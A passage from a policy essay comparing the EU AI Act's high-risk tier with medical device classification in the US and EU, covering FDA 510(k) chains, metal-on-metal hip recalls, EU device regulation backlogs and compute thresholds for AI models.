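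Toy recalls offer more data on self-certification. The EU lets many toy makers certify their own products, while the United States requires outside testing. In a 2018 study cited by Smuha and Yeung, Larson and Jordan found that toy recalls over two years were nine to 20 times more frequent in the EU. They concluded that self-certification fails to keep unsafe toys off the market. But a recall happens only when someone finds a fault, so part of the gap could come from more active inspectors or different recall rules. The comparison also depends on visible defects, such as a loose part that an inspector can find by pulling on a toy, whereas finding bias in a recruitment program requires running many applications through it.

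The best reply to the critics is that documents make later enforcement possible. Suppose an authority suspects the hotel program of bias two years after its release. If the company kept a file, the authority can rerun the tests and compare the results, instead of having to reconstruct which data the company used and what its tests found. The file is also evidence against the company if it recorded a bias and released the program anyway, and if the company invented its results, the authority can catch it in a false statement.

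Writing the file can also make a company examine its own product, depending on what the file must contain. A company can satisfy a request to "describe your procedure for detecting bias" with a paragraph copied from a consultant's template, but it has to measure the program's output to honestly report what percentage of men and women the program labels "relevant". Standards that require results would do more for safety than standards that require only procedures. This is one reason the missing standards on data and accuracy matter more than the finished one on quality management.

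Both benefits depend on someone reading the file, or at least on the company believing that someone might. Testing the hotel program honestly takes months, but a company can write a convincing description of such testing in a few days. If authorities only check that the documents exist, a careless company will pass just as a careful one that spent more on testing will.

### Would a narrower tier help?

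If legislators removed everything from Annex III except recruitment, the hotel program's maker would still go through the same steps, judge the program's remaining risk itself and sign its own declaration. The emphasis on process would probably remain too, because Schnitzer and colleagues found it consistent with EU product safety law in general, including laws that cover a single kind of product. Most of what Smuha and Yeung criticise comes from letting companies check themselves and would be a problem in a tier of any size. They describe public authorities as "twice-removed" from most of the real compliance work. They also fault the Commission's original proposal for leaving out harmful uses, a criticism that doesn't support shortening the list.

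With a shorter list of high-risk systems, inspectors could read a larger share of the files after a sale. Standards could also be more specific. A standard for recruitment software could require comparing selection rates between groups, which would make little sense for a program that controls a water supply.

The size of the tier may also affect whether outside assessment is practical. If notified bodies could examine 300 systems a year, a tier of 3,000 would take them ten years and a tier of 300 would take one. But the Act's stated reason for relying mostly on self-assessment was that professional certifiers lacked experience with these kinds of risk, and they would have lacked it even if the list had been short. Providers pay notified bodies for their work, so the number of assessors could grow with demand, although medical device makers have had to queue for certificates. PIP also had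 an outside assessor, so adding assessors would help only if they tested the systems.

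## What happened when the United States put many medical devices in its strictest class?

In 1976, the US Congress sorted medical devices into three classes and planned for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), rather than the manufacturers, to examine every device in the strictest class before sale. But for decades, the FDA allowed many of those devices to be sold after a much lighter check.

### Three classes and two routes

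The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the FDA's system for classifying medical devices in *Medical Devices* (2009). Class I covers the lowest-risk devices, such as elastic bandages and reading glasses, which need only general controls like good manufacturing practice. Class II devices, such as powered bone drills, may also need special controls like a patient registry. Class III devices, such as pacemakers and replacement heart valves, support life, matter greatly to health or could pose an unreasonable risk, and the FDA doesn't know enough to be confident that lighter controls would keep patients safe.

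A new kind of device enters Class III automatically, however harmless it seems, unless the FDA moves it down or finds it equivalent to a device that doesn't need full approval. The class therefore includes, by design, devices whose risks are unknown and some that don't need such strict regulation.

A Class III device normally needs premarket approval, which requires the maker to provide evidence that the device is safe and effective. Most other devices that need a review go through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show only that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale.

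| | Premarket approval | 510(k) clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical data | Usually | Usually not |
| Factory inspection as part of the review | Yes | Generally not |
| Average cost to the FDA, 2005 | $870,000 | $18,200 |
| Standard fee for the maker, 2009 | $200,725 | $3,693 |

In a 510(k) review, the FDA first asks whether the new device has the same intended use as the old one. If it does, the FDA asks whether the technology is the same and, if not, whether the differences raise new types of safety or effectiveness questions. Finally, it checks whether the maker's descriptions or test results demonstrate equivalence. For example, a digital heart monitor passed by comparison with an analogue one. The older device may have passed the same way. GAO noted that a device submitted in 2008 could therefore be compared with the 20th version of something sold before 1976.

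Manufacturers listed about 50,000 devices with the FDA between 2003 and 2007. Of these, about 67% were exempt from review before sale, 31% went through 510(k) review, and 1% had premarket approval.

### Devices that waited for a decision

Congress made an exception for types of Class III device that were already on sale in May 1976. Companies could sell these, and new devices equivalent to them, through 510(k) until the FDA either required approval or moved the type to a lower class. By the late 1980s, the FDA had done neither for many types. In 1990, Congress gave it until December 1995 to decide which of these belonged in Class III.

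The FDA listed 117 unresolved types in 1994 and sorted them by priority. GAO checked what had happened to them by October 2008.

| FDA's view of the types in 1994 | Types | Moved to a lower class | Approval now required | Still on 510(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreasonably high risk | 15 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| In use, less urgent | 27 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Likely to suit a lower class | 31 | 23 | 1 | 7 |
| Rarely used | 44 | 4 | 39 | 1 |
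| Total | 117 | 45 | 53 | 19 |

The total overstates the FDA's activity, because 39 of the 53 types for which it required approval had largely fallen out of use. The agency also had little success in resolving the most dangerous types first. After 14 years, 27% of the high-risk types were unresolved, compared with 26% of the less urgent ones and 23% of those likely to suit a lower class.

Between 2003 and 2007 the FDA cleared 228 Class III submissions through 510(k), more than the 170 original applications it approved through the strict route. The FDA's database listed 66% of the 228 as implantable, life-sustaining or of significant risk. The FDA was more sceptical of Class III 510(k) submissions than of others, finding 29% not equivalent, compared with 3% for Classes I and II.

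Even if the FDA had required approval for all of these, most implants would have stayed on the less demanding route. The same database lists 2,617 cleared Class II submissions as implantable, life-sustaining or of significant risk, about 17 times as many as in Class III. Special controls may have been enough for many of them, but a device's class was clearly only a rough guide to its danger.

GAO recommended that the FDA promptly decide how to regulate the remaining device types. In 2009, the FDA began work on 26 types, including some that weren't on the 1994 list, but it missed its goal of finishing by mid-2015. GAO recorded the work as complete in December 2019, 43 years after Congress created the classes.

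### The Institute of Medicine's verdict

The FDA also asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, whether 510(k) protected patients and encouraged innovation. The institute's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) concluded that the process generally wasn't intended to evaluate safety and effectiveness, and couldn't while it relied on equivalence to earlier devices. Each new device could be compared with an earlier one, forming a chain, and the FDA had never individually evaluated most of the devices at the start of these chains. When it classified these older devices, its advisers considered the risks of each type, much as the legislators who wrote the AI Act's Annex III judged whole categories of use.

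The committee wanted Congress to replace 510(k) for Class II devices with a system that checked safety before and after sale, once the FDA had gathered enough information to design one. It also told the FDA to deal promptly with the 26 high-risk device types still going through the less demanding 510(k) process, according to Infection Control Today (2011).

It didn't believe that unsafe devices had caused a public health crisis, and it thought doctors' long use of older devices justified some confidence in them. But it found the data on devices after sale too poor to be useful for judging their safety, so it had little evidence for this reassurance.

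### Metal-on-metal hips

A metal-on-metal hip is an artificial joint in which a metal ball moves in a metal cup. Wear can release metal particles that damage the surrounding tissue. The FDA listed these hips among its 15 high-risk device types in 1994 and planned to propose a rule requiring approval by 1996.

DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, sold a metal-on-metal hip implant called the ASR XL in the United States after a 510(k) clearance that involved no clinical study. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced the implant's chain of equivalence through 95 devices over more than five decades. None of the earlier hips combined its porous surface, metal-on-metal joint and large ball. DePuy compared each feature with a different set of devices, some of them partial hip replacements in which the metal ball moved against the patient's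 own cartilage. The metal-on-metal part of the chain ended with three pre-1976 hips that manufacturers had discontinued because so many patients needed repeat surgery.

By 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales had reported that about 13% of patients with an ASR XL needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled its ASR hips worldwide that year. According to *Living with a recalled implant*, about 93,000 patients had received either the ASR XL or a "resurfacing" version that preserved more of the thigh bone.

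The resurfacing version didn't belong to either of the older hip types on the lighter route, so DePuy applied for premarket approval in 2007. In August 2009, the FDA refused to approve it without significant additional data. Johnson & Johnson, in *Our Response to the New York Times Regarding the ASR Hip System*, denied that the FDA had identified a safety problem in its refusal letter. But *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* (Wienroth, McCormack and Joyce, 2014) reports that 7.5% of patients with the resurfacing version in England and Wales needed another operation within three years, more than twice the official benchmark. The strict route therefore kept a poor implant off the American market, while the lighter route let in a closely related one. This is only one pair of products, but both came from the same manufacturer in the same period, so those factors can't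 easily explain the contrast.

In 2001, the FDA's advisers unanimously agreed that metal-on-metal hips mattered greatly to patients' health and recommended keeping them in Class III. In January 2013, 17 years later than planned, the agency proposed requiring premarket approval for them. It issued the final order, *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval*, in February 2016.

### Why did it take so long?

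Class III was probably too broad. Excluding the 44 rarely used device types, the FDA had moved more than half of the rest (41 of 73) to a lower class by 2008. Some of these may have needed the strictest review at first, before doctors gained experience with them and before Congress gave the FDA more ways to control Class II devices in 1990.

The length of the list doesn't explain why the FDA took so long to deal with the hip implants, though. The agency had identified them as high-risk in 1994 and could have dealt with them before stair-climbing wheelchairs. A narrower class would have shortened the queue, but the FDA might still not have put the hip implants first.

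Money was a more serious obstacle. At 2005 prices, the FDA would have spent about $290 million more if all 342 Class III submissions it reviewed through 510(k) between 2003 and 2007 had gone through premarket approval. That is more than the roughly $273 million it would have spent on all 14,999 510(k) reviews in those years. The actual increase would have been smaller, because the FDA would have moved some device types to a lower class and some companies would have given up. But even the 2009 fee for an approval application covered less than a quarter of the 2005 cost of reviewing one, so each extra application would have strained the budget. FDA officials told GAO that they would act as resources and priorities allowed.

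Political will is harder to measure. Congress set a deadline for sorting the old device types but no final date for requiring approval, and the FDA's 1994 plan had no completion dates either. The agency started its last push in the year GAO criticised it, and a 2012 law helped by replacing full regulations with simpler orders. This suggests outside pressure mattered, though the FDA might have acted anyway. The agency worked quickly on rarely used devices, which had few manufacturers to object and would have produced few applications to review, so either weak opposition or a light workload could explain its speed.

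The default rule made all three problems worse. Companies could keep selling devices while the FDA delayed, so they had little reason to press for a decision that might require expensive trials. If Congress had made approval compulsory in 1995 for every device type that the FDA hadn't moved to a lower class, manufacturers of safe devices would have had a strong reason to press the FDA to reclassify them.

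The FDA kept its approval process demanding but continued to let many devices that were supposed to go through it use a weaker process, so this isn't quite dilution.

### What happens when devices move down?

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) examined what happened after the FDA moved established device types to a lower class. Such a move can save companies a lot of money. In a survey of 204 mostly young firms, the average cost of dealing with the FDA was $75 million for a device that needed premarket approval and $24 million for one that needed 510(k) clearance.

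In a simple before-and-after comparison, a general boom in medical technology could look like an effect of the rules. Rogers therefore subtracted the change seen for similar devices that stayed in their class. Suppose companies filed 8 patents a year for a type of device before the move and 26 after it, while patents for similar devices rose from 8 to 12. The estimated effect is 18 − 4 = 14 extra patents a year, or 175% of the original 8.

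The comparison works only if the devices that the FDA moved to a lower class would have followed the same trend as the comparison group had they not been moved. Rogers used three comparison groups: devices with similar earlier figures, devices for similar ailments, and devices that the FDA moved to a lower class later. The groups' trends hadn't diverged before the moves, which makes the assumption more believable.

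| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 140–337% more patents and new device submissions | 62% more patents, but not statistically significant in the preferred comparison |
| Firms entering for the first time | 600% more, in FDA submissions | 72% more, in patent data |
| Prices of related procedures | No clear change | 32% lower |
| Serious adverse events | No consistent change, possible rise in hospitalisations | 61–71% fewer hospitalisations, and probably fewer deaths |

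The 600% increase started from a low base. Only 0.1 new firms a year had entered each device type before the move, so the increase amounts to about six extra firms per type in a decade. The price result covers only the 15 types that Rogers could link to outpatient procedures.

### Could lawsuits replace safety reviews?

Rogers attributes the fall in injuries from devices that moved to Class I partly to legal liability. A company that has met the FDA's requirements can sometimes use this as a defence when an injured patient sues. If the FDA drops the requirements, the company loses the defence.

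Suppose a redesign would cost $2 million and prevent injuries that would lead to $10 million in damages. If the defence defeats 90% of claims, the redesign saves the company only $1 million, so it keeps the old design. Without the defence, the redesign saves $10 million, so the company pays for it. But a small firm with $1.5 million in assets can't lose more than that, so it may still keep the old design.

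The data partly fit this account. After devices moved to Class I, larger companies became much more likely to patent safety improvements, while smaller ones responded less and their serious events fell less. A 2015 move of devices that already lacked the legal protection brought no detectable safety gain.

How much protection the companies lost is less certain. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a patient sue over the design, manufacture and warnings of a device with 510(k) clearance. At least some of the moves Rogers studied came in 1998, after *Lohr* may already have weakened the companies' defence. Premarket approval gives companies more protection. The court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that it blocks many claims under state law, so moving a dangerous device into the strictest class can make it harder for injured patients to sue.

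Liability also takes effect late. In 2013, Johnson & Johnson offered about 8,000 American claimants an estimated $2.47 billion over the ASR hips, after patients had had their operations. Wienroth and colleagues report that DePuy never accepted that the hip was defective.

### How far do the results go?

The safety evidence is weakest for devices leaving the top class. Rogers had only 12 cases of the FDA moving a device type from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, and the preferred estimate suggests hospitalisations may have risen. The FDA also chose types it considered safe enough to move, so the results can't predict what would happen if it moved pacemakers or devices chosen at random.

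Adverse event reports are an imperfect measure of safety because their number also depends on how many people use a device and how often they report injuries. For the 15 device types that moved to Class I and had procedure data, Rogers adjusted for use and still found a fall in reports. Too few of the types that left Class III had procedure data to make the same adjustment.

Older device types did better after moving to a less strict class. On average, the estimated effect of moving on the share of reports that were serious fell to zero at about 30 years on the market for Class III devices and 63 years for Class II devices. More than 80% of Class III devices have been on the market for over 30 years, which Rogers takes as a sign that many could safely move down.

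Metal-on-metal hips show why a device type's age alone is not enough to judge its risk. Surgeons had used them before 1976, so the type was more than 30 years old when DePuy sold the ASR XL in the United States. The danger came from a new combination of features. Rogers's argument depends on engineers understanding how a device fails, and a type's decades on the market don't guarantee that they understand how each new design fails.

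The study also didn't test the main claim about dilution, because it didn't measure whether FDA reviewers gave the remaining Class III devices more scrutiny after others left that class. But it makes a good case that overbroad classes discourage companies from developing and selling devices.

### How often do devices change class?

The FDA can reclassify a type of device on its own initiative or after a manufacturer petitions it, but either process can be slow. The FDA took nearly a decade to move soft contact lenses to a lower class, finishing in 1994, largely because it relied on data that belonged to manufacturers.

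Since 1997, the maker of a new kind of device has also been able to avoid Class III through the De Novo route, without waiting for the FDA to reclassify the whole type. The maker asks the FDA to put the device directly in Class I or II, and has to show that established controls are enough to make it safe and effective. Competitors can then seek clearance through the lighter 510(k) route by comparing their own devices with that one.

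The FDA can move device types to a lower class on its own initiative, but it has rarely moved them out of Class III this way. Rogers's study includes 12 such moves between 1980 and 2015, about one every three years, although this count leaves out moves made in response to petitions and device types that had never gone through premarket approval. The FDA moved 45 of the old device types on its 1994 list to a lower class in 14 years, but only after Congress had ordered it to review them. Moves from Class II to Class I also came mostly in batches after new laws.

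### Medical software and AI

Congress has also narrowed device regulation by changing what counts as a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded several kinds of software, including programs for hospital administration and encouraging a healthy lifestyle. It also excluded some decision support software, which gives doctors recommendations, as long as the doctors can review the reasons themselves. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for that exclusion.

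Most AI-enabled devices that the FDA has authorised are in Class II and reached the market through 510(k). A smaller number used De Novo, and very few needed premarket approval. Long chains of comparison are therefore a bigger problem for medical AI than the size of Class III. Suppose a program that looks for strokes on brain scans is cleared by comparison with an older program. The two have the same purpose, but the new one may have been trained on scans from different hospitals and make different mistakes. The FDA can ask for test results to check this, and patients' safety depends largely on how demanding those tests are.

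The FDA loosened its approach further on 6 January 2026, when it revised its guidance on decision support software and on low-risk wellness products. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, although neither document specifically mentions AI. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider it unusual that the FDA made such substantial changes without asking for public comment.

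The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that, under the new policy, the FDA will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a health professional. The agency will also give less scrutiny to some wellness products that measure things such as blood pressure or blood glucose. *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, adds that the relaxed approach covers some prediction software and wearables that take measurements without piercing the skin. On the same day, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software.

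When the FDA relaxes enforcement for a type of software, that software can still be a device, and a later commissioner could start enforcing the rules again without a new law. The FDA can't apply device rules to the software Congress excluded in 2016, because it isn't legally a device. Relaxing enforcement lets the FDA correct a mistake quickly, but it gives companies less certainty about which rules they will have to follow than a legal exclusion would.

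## What happened when Europe moved more medical devices into higher classes?

The United States put many devices in its strictest class and then let companies sell them after a lighter check. The EU wanted more products reviewed, and reviewed more strictly. In 2017 it adopted one regulation for medical devices and another for in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples such as blood. The regulations moved many products into classes that need an outside assessment and made manufacturers of established products apply for new certificates under the stricter rules.

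### The classes

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) explains that a product's class depends on its intended purpose and inherent risks. For laboratory tests, the class also reflects the danger to other people, because donated blood can infect recipients if a test misses HIV.

| Medical devices | Laboratory tests | Notified body needed? |
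|---|---|---|
| Class I, low risk (wheelchairs) | Class A (specimen containers) | No, apart from exceptions such as sterile products |
| Class IIa, low to medium risk (hearing aids) | Class B (home pregnancy tests) | Yes |
| Class IIb, medium to high risk (ventilators) | Class C (genetic tests) | Yes |
| Class III, high risk (pacemakers) | Class D (HIV tests) | Yes, with extra checks for some products |

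The line between the first row and the second matters most to a small company. The company can sign its own declaration for a device in the first row, but for a device in a higher class it must find a notified body, pay it and wait for a certificate.

### What moved up

Under the old law, most stand-alone medical software was in class I. Rule 11 of the device regulation puts software in at least class IIa if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. It goes in class IIb if such a decision could seriously damage someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors the body's processes is in class IIa or IIb. All other software is in class I.

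Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) reports that Rule 11 has moved most medical software into higher classes, including most apps that help patients manage their own conditions. Mondaq's *From complexity to clarity* puts nearly all software in class IIa or above, which leaves little in class I. These are lawyers' descriptions rather than counts, so they don't show how many programs changed class.

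The change for laboratory tests was larger. The Commission estimated in 2021 that notified bodies had checked about 8% of tests under the old law and would check about 80% under the new one. Its later *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) gives no percentage, but says that a "greater proportion" now needs outside review and that notified bodies had issued 1,551 certificates for tests under the old law. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) reports that they had issued 2,318 certificates under the new law and received 3,418 applications by the end of February 2026. One certificate can cover many tests, so these figures don't measure the share of tests needing review.

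The Commission also found that the rules for tests copied the device rules too closely. The law treats a sterile class A test like a sterile class I device, which may infect a patient if it isn't properly sterilised. But the test never touches a patient, and its sterility only keeps the chemicals stable.

### Four extensions

The device regulation was due to apply from May 2020 and the test regulation from May 2022. Products with certificates or declarations under the old law could stay on sale for a few more years. The EU then changed the dates four times.

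| Extension adopted | What it changed | New date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Start of the device regulation | 26 May 2021 |
| January 2022 | End of the transition for older tests | 2025 to 2027, depending on class |
| March 2023 | End of the transition for older devices | End of 2027 for higher-risk devices, end of 2028 for the rest |
| June 2024 | End of the transition for older tests, again | End of 2027, 2028 or 2029, depending on class |

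The 2020 delay was a response to the COVID-19 pandemic. The 2023 extension followed warnings that certificates would expire before notified bodies could replace them. BioWorld's *Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing* (2022) counted more than 17,000 old device certificates due to expire by the end of 2024. At the time of the survey, notified bodies had received about four applications for every certificate they had issued.

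Under the later deadlines, the most dangerous products have to switch to the new law first. But a high-risk implant certified under the old law can still be on sale in December 2027, more than ten years after the EU decided the old law was inadequate.

### How long was the queue?

The best figures come from the Austrian National Public Health Institute, which surveys every notified body for the Commission. Its totals are cumulative.

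| | February 2021 | October 2022 | October 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device applications | 1,840 | 8,120 | 28,037 | 32,898 |
| Device certificates | 224 | 1,990 | 10,497 | 18,010 |
| Test applications | 249 | 822 | 2,200 | 3,418 |
| Test certificates | 7 | 268 | 1,273 | 2,318 |

The applications include some that were refused or withdrawn and some for changes to existing certificates, so the difference between applications and certificates isn't a true backlog. Still, device applications per certificate fell from about 4.1 in October 2022 to 1.8 in February 2026.

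Certification still takes a long time. For a new certificate covering both a company's quality management system and a device, 51% of notified bodies reported taking 13 to 18 months after signing a contract, 31% reported 19 to 24 months and 10% reported longer. Manufacturers cause some of this delay. Only 14 of the 52 notified bodies for devices said that more than half of the files they received were complete. The Commission found that manufacturers and notified bodies each accounted for about half of the time.

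At first there were too few notified bodies. Each had to qualify again under the new regulations, which took an average of 1,041 days for devices. The number approved for devices rose from 18 in 2020 to 52 in 2025, and the number approved for tests rose from four to 19, according to *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, the notified bodies' association. By 2025, manufacturers and others the Commission consulted no longer saw capacity as a main problem for devices. That year, Team-NB's members cut their assessment staff by 8% and their outside contractors by 21%. Eglovitch (2026), in *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*, attributes the fall in staff to a lighter workload.

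### Did the higher classes cause the delays?

For devices, the higher classes were probably not the main reason notified bodies struggled. These bodies had issued 25,034 device certificates under the old law, and they received slightly fewer applications under the new one (23,174, excluding 9,724 requests for changes). The comparison is rough, since one application can lead to several certificates and some companies have yet to apply or have given up. But it suggests that notified bodies were mostly struggling to replace old certificates under stricter rules, with too few approved bodies and during a pandemic. They would have faced most of that work even if no device had changed class.

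Laboratory tests are better for studying the effect of a wider tier, because applications already total more than twice the old number of certificates. Yet waits are somewhat shorter for tests than for devices. Of the notified bodies issuing combined certificates for tests, 25% took 6 to 12 months and 67% took 13 to 18 months. Many class B and C tests have until 2028 or 2029 to switch, so the largest group may not have applied yet.

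The official survey also allows a crude check of whether lower-risk tests were crowding out those in class D, the highest-risk class. If they were, class D tests should have fallen further behind as the total grew. In March 2023, notified bodies had issued 15 certificates for every 100 class D applications and 40 for every 100 others. By February 2026, the figures were 61 and 72. Class D tests were still behind, partly because they can need extra testing by a reference laboratory, but the gap had narrowed. These figures don't measure how carefully reviewers read the files, and they would have looked better if reviewers had spent less time on each one.

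More reviewers would not have removed most of the expense. In the Commission's evaluation, 56 manufacturers reported an average total cost of €882,988 for their latest full quality management system certificate, while notified bodies reported charging an average of €48,968 for this type. The figures come from different surveys, but a gap that large means most of the money went on evidence, documents and the companies' own staff.

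### Fewer arguments about classes

National authorities reported fewer decisions on disputes between manufacturers and notified bodies over a device's class under the new device regulation than under the old law. Nine countries reported 23 under the new regulation, while eleven had reported 167 under the old law between 2014 and 2021. If wide tiers encourage disputes about definitions, the number should have risen.

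Rule 11 may explain the fall, because a company gains little by arguing that its program is a borderline case when almost all medical software needs a notified body. The Commission warns against drawing conclusions from the fall, because legal costs and slow courts also affect how many disputes reach a decision, and many products have not yet switched to the new rules.

Disagreements over classification also persist. Of the reasons notified bodies gave the Austrian institute for refusing device applications, 16% were that the product was in the wrong class or wasn't a medical device. National authorities take an average of 347 days to settle borderline cases together through an informal procedure.

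### Did products disappear?

There is little official evidence on how many devices were withdrawn. The EU has never had a complete list of the devices on its market, so the Commission concluded that it couldn't credibly estimate how much the regulations alone had reduced supply. Since January 2025, manufacturers have had to warn authorities before they stop supplying a product if stopping could seriously harm patients or public health. Authorities had received 40 warnings by the time of the Commission's evaluation, about a third of them for devices with no alternative.

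Exemptions are another sign of strain. Since 2020, national authorities have granted 750 exemptions that let manufacturers sell devices without the normal assessment. They have also granted 49 for tests since 2022. Several countries may have exempted the same product, so the number of products may be lower.

Surveys by the manufacturers' association MedTech Europe, which the Commission cites, are bleaker. In 2022 more than half of manufacturers planned to cut the number of devices they sold. In 2024 only 52% intended to move their "orphan" devices, those for rare conditions or small groups of patients, to the new rules, and 29% would move none. These are stated plans from companies that wanted lighter rules. Some of the planned cuts may also have ordinary commercial causes, since manufacturers mentioned low sales and products near the end of their lives.

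Doctors and hospitals have less reason to exaggerate. The BioMed Alliance, a group of medical societies, lists devices becoming unavailable among health professionals' concerns in its *Review of the EU medical device regulations* (2025). The Commission cites other surveys in which 61% of European hospital pharmacists reported shortages. Without a comparable figure from before 2021, nobody can tell how many of those shortages came from the regulations rather than the pandemic or broken supply chains.

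Team-NB's members withdrew 1,090 certificates in 2025, up from 714 in 2024 but well below the 1,881 of 2016. The reasons included bankruptcy, a change of notified body and the end of the old law, as well as failed assessments, so the count alone doesn't show what effect the move to higher classes had.

### Are patients safer?

The EU tightened its rules after several scandals, including those over PIP's breast implants, metal-on-metal hips and surgical mesh. The Commission traced these to weak clinical data, poor supervision of notified bodies, patchy reporting by manufacturers and little coordination between countries. None of these faults comes from classifying a product too low. Breast implants had been in class III, the highest class, since 2003, and a notified body had certified PIP. The case for stricter assessment is therefore much stronger than the case for moving lower-risk products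 into higher classes, although the EU did both in the same laws.

There is no good evidence that patients have become either safer or less safe. Between 2022 and 2024, manufacturers' reports of serious incidents rose by more than 20%, but the Commission couldn't tell whether devices had become more dangerous or companies had become better at reporting. Corrective actions, such as recalls, rose by only about 1%. National authorities now check more than eight times as many product samples as before, but that increase doesn't show what the checks have achieved.

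The Commission also notes that no major safety crisis has occurred under the new regulations. That is weak evidence, because PIP's fraud went on for several years before anyone stopped it. Most devices on the market still have certificates under the old law, and there were no reliable EU-wide safety statistics before the change. Incident reports also leave out any harm to patients who couldn't get a withdrawn device.

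### A triage app in class IIa

The AI Act relies on these classes, because Article 6(1) makes AI in a regulated product high risk only if the product needs an outside assessment. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, the Act "builds on the sectoral risk classification" rather than setting a product's risk level itself.

Suppose a company sells an app for people with sore throats or mild rashes. Users enter their symptoms, and the app uses a machine-learning model to recommend rest, a visit to a pharmacist or a doctor's appointment.

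1. The company intends the app to help people decide whether they need treatment, so it is a medical device.
2. Rule 11 applies because the app provides information for such decisions. If bad advice is unlikely to cause serious harm, the app is in class IIa.
3. A class IIa device needs a notified body.
4. The app is itself a product under the device regulation and needs an outside assessment, so Article 6(1) makes it a high-risk AI system.

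The company can't use the Article 6(3) filter, so from August 2028 it will have to meet the AI Act's requirements on data, human oversight and accuracy as well as the device rules. It can combine the paperwork and the assessment for both sets of rules.

Device law describes this app as low to medium risk, but the AI Act puts it in the same tier as software that controls a pacemaker. Device law requires a more demanding assessment for higher classes, while the AI Act applies the same list of requirements to both products. If Rule 11 puts too many products in the higher classes, the AI Act therefore puts too many in this tier.

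There is a reasonable argument for linking the AI Act's duties to medical device classes. Legislators didn't have to write a second list of dangerous medical products, and a company that already has a notified body and a technical file can add the AI requirements more cheaply than one starting from nothing. But experts set the device classes with different consequences in mind, and someone deciding whether an app needs a notified body may not consider whether it also needs the AI Act's full set of duties.

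If the company replaced the model with fixed rules written entirely by doctors, the app would probably fall outside the Act's definition of AI but stay in class IIa. If it sold a version for sorting emergency patients, that version would also be high risk under Annex III, so it would stay high risk even in a lower device class.

### The proposal to move some devices back down

On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed changes to both regulations. It judged that several requirements were out of proportion to the risks and that repeated extensions had not solved the underlying problems. The proposal would move some software, reusable surgical instruments and accessories to active implants into lower classes. It would also replace the five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews by notified bodies, and create faster routes for breakthrough and orphan devices.

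A Commission official said the new Rule 11 should match software's class more closely to its clinical risk, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Lawyers disagree about whether it would. In *Medical devices EU Commission proposes MDR and IVDR revision*, A&O Shearman expects that the rule could move significantly more software into class I. In *European Commission proposes dramatic simplification overhaul*, Bristows thinks it would mainly confirm that almost no medical software belongs in that class. Bristows also notes that the proposal leaves the classes for laboratory tests unchanged, although those rules brought in the most new products.

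If the new Rule 11 put the sore-throat app in class I, the app would no longer need a notified body or count as high risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. LexBlog notes that the change could reduce the number of medical AI products covered by the Act's high-risk rules. Legislators could therefore shrink the high-risk tier by changing the device rules, without amending the tier's definition in the Act.

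The Commission also wanted to loosen the link directly by moving the two device regulations from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B. AI in Section B products can still be high risk, but the Act's requirements don't apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission would have had to take those requirements into account when it wrote detailed device rules. The European Parliament backed the move by a large majority on 26 March 2026, as Medical Device Network reported. But the deal of 7 May that led to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 kept medical devices in Section A, so the AI Act will apply to them in full, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz.

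The rest of the proposal is moving separately and more slowly. After the May deal, BEUC, the European consumer organisation, still expected Parliament and the national governments to adopt their positions during 2026 (*Revision of the EU Medical Devices Regulations*, 2026). They would then have to agree on a common text before any device could change class.

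## Why does a fixed computing threshold catch more AI models each year?

A fixed computing threshold can cover more AI models without any change to the law, because developers train larger models over time. By contrast, a medical device changes class only when someone changes the rules or the decision about that device.

### What lawmakers are counting

Training computation is the total arithmetic that a developer's chips perform to build a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A model learns by adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, as it works through text cut into short pieces called tokens. For most language models, each token takes about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. That gives a simple estimate:

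Training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Someone without those figures can estimate the compute from the hardware. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at an average of 40% of that speed, perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the European Commission's research centre, describes both methods and warns that compute is harder to estimate for complex model designs.

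Lawmakers use training compute as the measure because larger training runs usually produce more capable models, and because developers know early how much compute they will use. The law firm Pinsent Masons points to a passage in the AI Act that expects developers to know in advance when they will cross the threshold, because they have to allocate computing power before training starts. The measure also spares most companies from having to prove anything, since few software firms will ever spend as much on one model as Anthropic spent on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train that model, at a cost of a few tens of millions of dollars.

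### The lines in EU and US law

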